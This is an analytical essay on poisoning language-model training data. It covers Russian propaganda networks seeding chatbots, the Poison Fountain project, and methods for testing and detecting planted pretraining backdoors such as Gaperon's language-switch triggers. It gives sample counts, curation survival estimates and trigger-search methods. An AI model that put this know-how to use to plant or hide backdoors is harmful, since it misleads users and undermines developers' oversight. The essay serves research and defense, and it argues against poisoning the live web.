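The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It published 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to a report by the monitoring company NewsGuard, summarized in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Few people seem to read them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* infers that the sites are meant for web crawlers, because they have no search functions, broken scrolling and obvious mistranslations.

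#### What chatbots repeated

The Decoder reports that NewsGuard tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated false claims in 33% of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticizes this test because NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts, used obscure questions, and mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as false.

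The critics ran their own test in April 2025, asking four chatbots 13 questions and collecting 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Nearly all the citations came from Microsoft's Copilot, in response to very specific questions that reliable news sources had not covered. The critics therefore blame data voids, which are subjects on which a search finds little except propaganda.

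Later tests of other pro-Kremlin material also gave very different rates:

- The research group Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by a sanctioned Russian organization. About one in six supported or amplified the claims, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026).
- In Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated false or contested claims in 70% and 71% of 128 answers each. The questions concerned subjects with little or no mainstream coverage.

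The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference between these tests' results. In the last test, models from two developers had almost identical rates, but the Global Disinformation Index attributes this to what the models found through search, so the similarity is not evidence that they were trained on the same pages.

Search can spread an invented claim quickly. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by how well they eat hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the post's title, the chatbots must have found the page through search, because retraining several models that fast is implausible.

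#### Whether training had any effect

No published test appears to have shown that the Pravda network changed a model through training. Tests of chatbots with search turned on cannot show this. The concentration of citations in obscure subjects does not rule out such a change, because a model may also have little other training text on those subjects.

The network's articles are unlikely to have had a large effect on the chatbots that NewsGuard tested in early 2025. As late as November 2024, Common Crawl, a public web archive, contained only 37 articles from the network's English site, according to DFRLab, though developers' own crawlers may have collected more.

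By November 2025, the archive had about 40,000 of these pages. DFRLab expects them to affect future models but could not test this because the training data of the large base model it used ends in December 2023. If a developer kept all 40,000 pages and each had 500 tokens, they would make up about 0.0003% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. When Graf and colleagues planted company preferences at about three times that rate, their fine-tuned models shifted by only 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points. But the network's share of the text on an obscure subject could be much larger, and its influence would probably be greatest there.

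To find out whether models learned a claim in training or found it through search, researchers could switch search off and ask about claims that appear only on the network's sites. They could then compare the answers of models trained before and after the pages reached the archive. If only the newer models repeated the claims, training would be the likely cause. That would still be a planted belief, not a backdoor, because the pages have no known trigger.

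The Social Design Agency, another Russian contractor, proposed using about 200,000 German web pages to influence search results and "train" six AI platforms, according to leaked documents described in Главком's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, which cites Bloomberg. The agency hoped to affect several companies' models with one set of pages, but the documents don't show that it succeeded.

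### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which began in January 2026, aims to make AI models in general less reliable by getting AI companies' crawlers to collect deliberately corrupted text for training. According to Futurism, a source told the news site The Register that the project's members work for major American AI companies. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) also attributes the project to people involved in AI development.

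Futurism describes the possible damage as theoretical, and no published test appears to have shown that the project has affected any model. Any effect would be hard to detect because the project has no known trigger or payload to test for. If a new model performed slightly worse than expected, a change in its data mixture or post-training would be at least as plausible a cause. Halder and colleagues' results also suggest that the damage would be small unless the corrupted text made up a noticeable share of the corpus.

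## How outsiders can test transfer between developers

Researchers who choose their own trigger and payload know what to test for, unlike anyone looking for the effects of Poison Fountain. They could use a harmless pair, such as the invented word and the switch to German, and follow the poisoned documents from a raw crawl to finished chatbots with tools that are already public.

### The full experiment

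The experiment would have five steps:

1. Copy part of a raw crawl to a closed system and add the poisoned documents to the copy. Nothing goes onto the live web.
2. Run the copy through three published curation recipes and count the poisoned documents that come out of each with the trigger and payload intact.
3. Train models from scratch on each of the three corpora, using three different tokenizers.
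4. Put every model through two different kinds of post-training.
5. Test every finished model, and clean control models, with and without the trigger.

FineWeb, DCLM and Nemotron-CC would be good recipes to compare. Each uses a different extraction program, DCLM has a strict quality classifier, and Nemotron-CC rewrites some of its pages. The two kinds of post-training should differ in how closely their data relates to the payload. If the payload is a switch to German, one could include many conversations in several languages and the other almost none.

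The poisoned set has to be large enough for the strictest recipe. DCLM would keep about 0.8% of public comments, by the rough estimate. Planting 31,250 would leave 250 on average, but the number would fall below that about half the time. Planting 50,000 would be safer because it would leave about 400. A recipe without a learned classifier would keep about 4,200 of the same 50,000.

That tenfold difference could disappear in training. A looser recipe also keeps more ordinary text, so if every model trains on an equally large sample of its corpus, sampling discards poisoned pages along with ordinary ones. Training each model on everything its recipe kept would preserve the difference, but some models would then train for much longer than others. Either choice is defensible if the researchers report how many poisoned documents survived curation and how many each model trained on.

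If a backdoor fails to appear, the researchers also need to know why. They can use the counts from step 2 to check whether enough poisoned documents got through. They could also do three extra runs, one per tokenizer, with a large number of poisoned documents added directly to the finished corpus, to test whether the models can learn the link at all.

### How many models it takes

Training a model for every combination of three recipes, three tokenizers and three random seeds takes 27 pretraining runs. Applying two kinds of post-training to each model produces 54 finished models. Three seeds are a bare minimum because success rates varied widely between otherwise identical runs in the experiments by Hu and colleagues.

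Outsiders can estimate the computing time from the same team's figures for a 4-billion-parameter model, which took 72 processor-days to pretrain and at most 5.7 to post-train.

| | Poisoned models only | With 9 clean runs | With 27 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining runs | 27 | 36 | 54 |
| Finished models | 54 | 72 | 108 |
| Processor-days | about 2,250 | about 3,000 | about 4,500 |

Nine clean runs, one for each pair of recipe and tokenizer, would probably be enough for a payload as unusual as a sudden switch to German. A payload that clean models sometimes show, such as a preference for one company, would need a clean control for every run. These totals leave out curation and the three extra runs.

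The researchers should report a success rate for every combination, since an average over all 54 models could hide a recipe that blocked the backdoor completely. Each combination of recipe, tokenizer and post-training stands for one imaginary developer, which makes 18 in all. Of the 153 possible pairs, the 36 that differ in all three respects most resemble two real companies. Even these pairs would share a model architecture, a size and a starting crawl, so the experiment would probably overstate how similar real developers' outcomes are.

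One set of runs could test several triggers at once, each with its own payload, as Bouger and colleagues did. This would take fewer runs, but post-training that removed one backdoor might weaken the others too.

### What a result of zero means

Suppose a tester gives a finished model 1,000 triggered prompts, draws one answer to each, and never sees the payload. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

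p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%, but only if the prompts are independent. A thousand small variations on 50 questions, or 20 answers to each of 50 questions, provide less information than a thousand different questions.

A bound of 0.3% doesn't rule out every backdoor of interest. In one test by Hu and colleagues, only about 0.07% of answers contained the payload. Lowering the bound to 0.05% would take about 6,000 independent prompts.

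The bound also applies only to the model tested, not to every model the same recipe could produce. If all three seeds of a combination show no backdoor, up to 63% of such training runs could still produce one, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/3)). Lowering that limit requires more training runs rather than more prompts, so it is much easier to show that a backdoor can transfer between two pipelines than to show that it can't.

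### Gaperon

The closest thing to such an experiment at a realistic scale is Gaperon, a family of French and English models with planted language switches. *Gaperon* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes models with 1.5, 8 and 24 billion parameters, trained on 2 to 4 trillion tokens. The team, at the French research institute Inria, also wanted to give safety researchers a realistic testbed, so it put harmless poison into every model's pretraining data and released the models openly.

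One trigger switches the output from English to French and another switches it to German. The team used 25,600 poisoned samples for each trigger, spread through the corpus so that a model trained on every sample once. They then tested the models on 1,000 documents from a newer web crawl, apparently with one continuation per document.

| Parameters | Switched to French | Switched to German |
|---|---|---|
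| 1.5 billion | 91.2% | 89.6% |
| 8 billion | 98.9% | 98.3% |
| 24 billion | 99.3% | 99.0% |

These results help address a weakness of the 72-model experiment, which used at most about 40 training tokens per parameter. The smallest Gaperon model was trained on more than 1,300 tokens per parameter and still learned both triggers. However, its training data included about 100 times as many poisoned samples as the 250 that sufficed in the earlier experiment, so the result doesn't show that 250 would be enough in a corpus of trillions of tokens. The poison also went directly into the training data of one developer's models, so Gaperon doesn't test filtering or transfer between developers.

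It has already helped researchers study how a model processes a trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German, and found internal features that separated triggered prompts from controls almost perfectly. Switching off these features often failed to stop the change of language, so features that detect a trigger well do not necessarily control the behaviour. Researchers could also put the Gaperon base models through several post-training recipes, which would test whether the backdoor survives them without any new pretraining.

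According to Bouger and colleagues, the Swiss model family in *Apertus* (2025) also has deliberate backdoors from pretraining, so two open developers have been willing to plant them. If the next two developers used the same poisoned samples, outsiders could compare the finished models directly. The extra cost would be tiny because both would be paying for pretraining anyway. Adding the samples before curation would make the test more informative.

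### Cheaper substitutes

Each cheaper test keeps some links of the chain and drops others.

| Substitute | What it can test | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Counting survivors without training | How many planted documents each recipe keeps | Whether any model learns from them |
| Resuming open checkpoints | Learning at different points in pretraining | Curation, and usually any comparison between developers |
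| A series of small models | Every combination of recipe, tokenizer and post-training | Complex payloads, and confidence about large models |
| Continued pretraining of released models | Learning in real model families with their own tokenizers | Curation, heavy dilution and the developers' own post-training |

#### Counting survivors

The cheapest test, and probably the best place to start, is to run the pages containing Graf and colleagues' planted comments through DCLM, FineWeb and Nemotron-CC and count how often the recipes keep the same comments. Graf and colleagues used one recipe, and the code for their method is public. No published study seems to have measured this overlap.

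In a similar test of quality classifiers, Godey and colleagues mixed 35 benchmark questions with 99,965 web documents and had four classifiers rank the whole collection. DCLM's classifier put every question from two of the three benchmarks in its top 5%, while the team's own classifier did not rank the benchmark questions noticeably higher than other documents. If a developer kept only that top 5%, the questions from those two benchmarks would become about 20 times as common in its corpus. Repeating the test with poisoned documents would take little computing power, but it would cover only one step of curation.

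#### Resuming open checkpoints

Some developers, such as the Pythia team, publish copies of a model saved during pretraining. Researchers can resume training from one of these copies, which saves most of the compute of a full training run, and study how a backdoor fades as the model then trains on clean text. To test transfer, they could train copies from two developers on the same poisoned documents. However, few developers publish such copies, and those available may come from very different points in training.

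#### Small models

Pretraining compute grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the tokens shrink in proportion to the parameters, a model a tenth of the size needs about a hundredth of the compute. The 27 runs would then need less compute than a single full-size run, and researchers could use ten seeds instead of three.

Tests on small models alone could miss a backdoor that larger models would learn, because the attack's success may depend on model size. The unauthorized command hardly worked in Hu and colleagues' smallest agents. A simple payload, such as a change of language, suits small models better. Even then, the researchers should repeat a few combinations at a larger size to see whether the recipes still rank in the same order.

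#### Continued pretraining

To compare Qwen3 and Llama 3, Bouger and colleagues trained each model on about 210 million tokens (50 steps of 1,024 4,096-token sequences). That is about 1/480 of the text in one of the full runs costed above.

Applying open post-training recipes after the poisoning would make this design more realistic. But the poison would still come at the end of pretraining, whereas most poisoned web pages would appear earlier.

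Outsiders could sensibly start by counting the poisoned documents that survive each recipe with their triggers intact, since a recipe that removes every trigger needs no training runs. They could then train small models on all the remaining combinations, and reserve the large runs for combinations where the small models' results differ.

### Testing closed models

Outsiders can't choose a closed model's training data, so they can only test it for the effects of text that was already public when the developer collected its corpus.

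#### Known markers and triggers

Canary strings and other data-tracing markers can show that a document, or a copy of it, reached a model. Zhang and colleagues discuss using harmless backdoors as canaries. A model's response to one would also show that the model had learned to link a trigger to a behaviour and kept that link through post-training.

A tester who knows the trigger needs only about 1,000 prompts per model, with web search switched off. Finding a trigger that appeared in enough web documents is harder. Papers about backdoors sometimes print their triggers together with the payload, but a handful of papers is probably too few to plant a backdoor. A model might also recognize a famous example and act as if it had the backdoor. Lasnier and colleagues replaced the trigger words with placeholders when they printed samples of Gaperon's training text, so later models can't learn the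 triggers from those samples.

#### Unknown triggers

Black-box testing, in which the tester sees only prompts and answers, rarely finds an unknown trigger because there are too many possible triggers to try. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tried about 24,000 random vocabulary tokens one at a time on backdoored models, with around 150 prompts for each. With only one prompt per candidate, this search would take 24,000 answers. Trying every pair of those tokens would take 576 million, and every sequence of three about 14 trillion. The invented word in the bicycle post could easily be three or more tokens long.

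The search over single tokens ranked the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, but the team had made this easier by putting the trigger on the candidate list. In some models, many random tokens also set off the unwanted behaviour, and in one of these the real trigger ranked 345th. A payload that almost never happens by chance, such as German answers to English questions, would produce far fewer false alarms.

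Letting a model write freely doesn't work much better. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* collected 512 free outputs from a model whose backdoor concerned a series of novels. Only one was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

Some triggers are easier to find because a model also responds to similar text. Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model with phrases for one American president as the trigger, and the names of two others then set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A tester who tried the names of a few politicians would probably have found it. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found that a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time in a small Gemma model, whereas Phi-4-mini models responded much less to partial triggers. The same search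 could therefore find a shared backdoor in one developer's model and miss it in another's.

#### Detection with access to the weights

The better detection results from 2026 require the model's weights, so outsiders can use these methods on open models only. Bullwinkel, Severi and their team, who work at Microsoft, rely on the fact that models often memorize the poisoned examples. Their scanner works in four steps:

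1. It prompts the model with only the markers that normally come before a user's message, which often makes the model recite training examples.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks the fragments by how strongly they change the model's attention and its predictions.
4. It tests whether any of the top ten changes the model's answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered. But all the backdoored models were poisoned during fine-tuning, and Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers. A model may memorize web documents less well if each appears only once among trillions of other tokens. Gaperon would be a good test of this because its triggers are known.

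*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that looks for a backdoor's trigger by computing a statistic from the model's weights, without running the model. In tests on two small fine-tuned models, its top candidate was one of the trigger's own tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoors. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker had changed the training to evade the scan. That failure matters less here, because someone who can only plant web pages can't change the training in this way. A more important limitation is that the method hasn't been tested on backdoors from pretraining.

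Methods for finding triggers based on meaning are less advanced. In a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out such a trigger when they knew the payload. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

#### Cooperation with developers

Developers can answer questions about their own corpora that outsiders can't. In the simplest form of cooperation, an independent body would give several developers the same list of texts known to be on the web, and each would report how many are in its final corpus. Godey and colleagues ran a similar search on public data. They looked for questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark, in the training data of two generations of OLMo. About 24% of the questions appeared word for word in the newer data, compared with 1% in the older. Some of the matches are generic questions that could come from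 anywhere.

Developers could also run a sealed set of test pages through their own curation pipelines and report how many of the poisoned pages survived. This would measure the inclusion probability pᵢ for a closed developer, which no outside test can do, and it would require no training and no live web pages. If a developer worried that a list of the surviving pages would reveal how its filters work, it could give its results to a government institute, which would publish only the totals and the overlap between developers. The institute would have to trust that each developer had used its real pipeline.

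The UK's AI Security Institute has already made a small contribution to this kind of work by supplying the trigger data for Gaperon. No closed developer appears to have published results from a shared test like the ones described here.

### Why researchers should not simply plant text on the web

Publishing a poisoned set and waiting for the next generation of chatbots would be the most realistic test, but the developers and their users would not have agreed to take part. Posting on other people's sites would also burden whoever runs them, and Graf and colleagues simulated their comments partly to avoid such harm.

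Researchers who posted poisoned documents on the web couldn't end the experiment by deleting them, because public archives keep copies that developers could go on collecting for years. A harmless payload, such as making a chatbot answer in German, would reduce the danger but not remove it. The sudden switch could confuse someone who needs urgent help, and anyone who learned the trigger could use it to disrupt a product.

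Telling developers in advance would be fairer, but they could then filter the text out, and the test would measure how well they act on a warning. The test might also teach researchers little. If no model responded, they would not know whether the documents had never reached the training data, the models had not learned the backdoor, or post-training had removed it.

Researchers could take much less risk by publishing a unique but meaningless string on their own website, on a page that explains its purpose. The string would not be meant to change how any model behaves. It could show whether several developers had collected the page, but only if their models memorized it.
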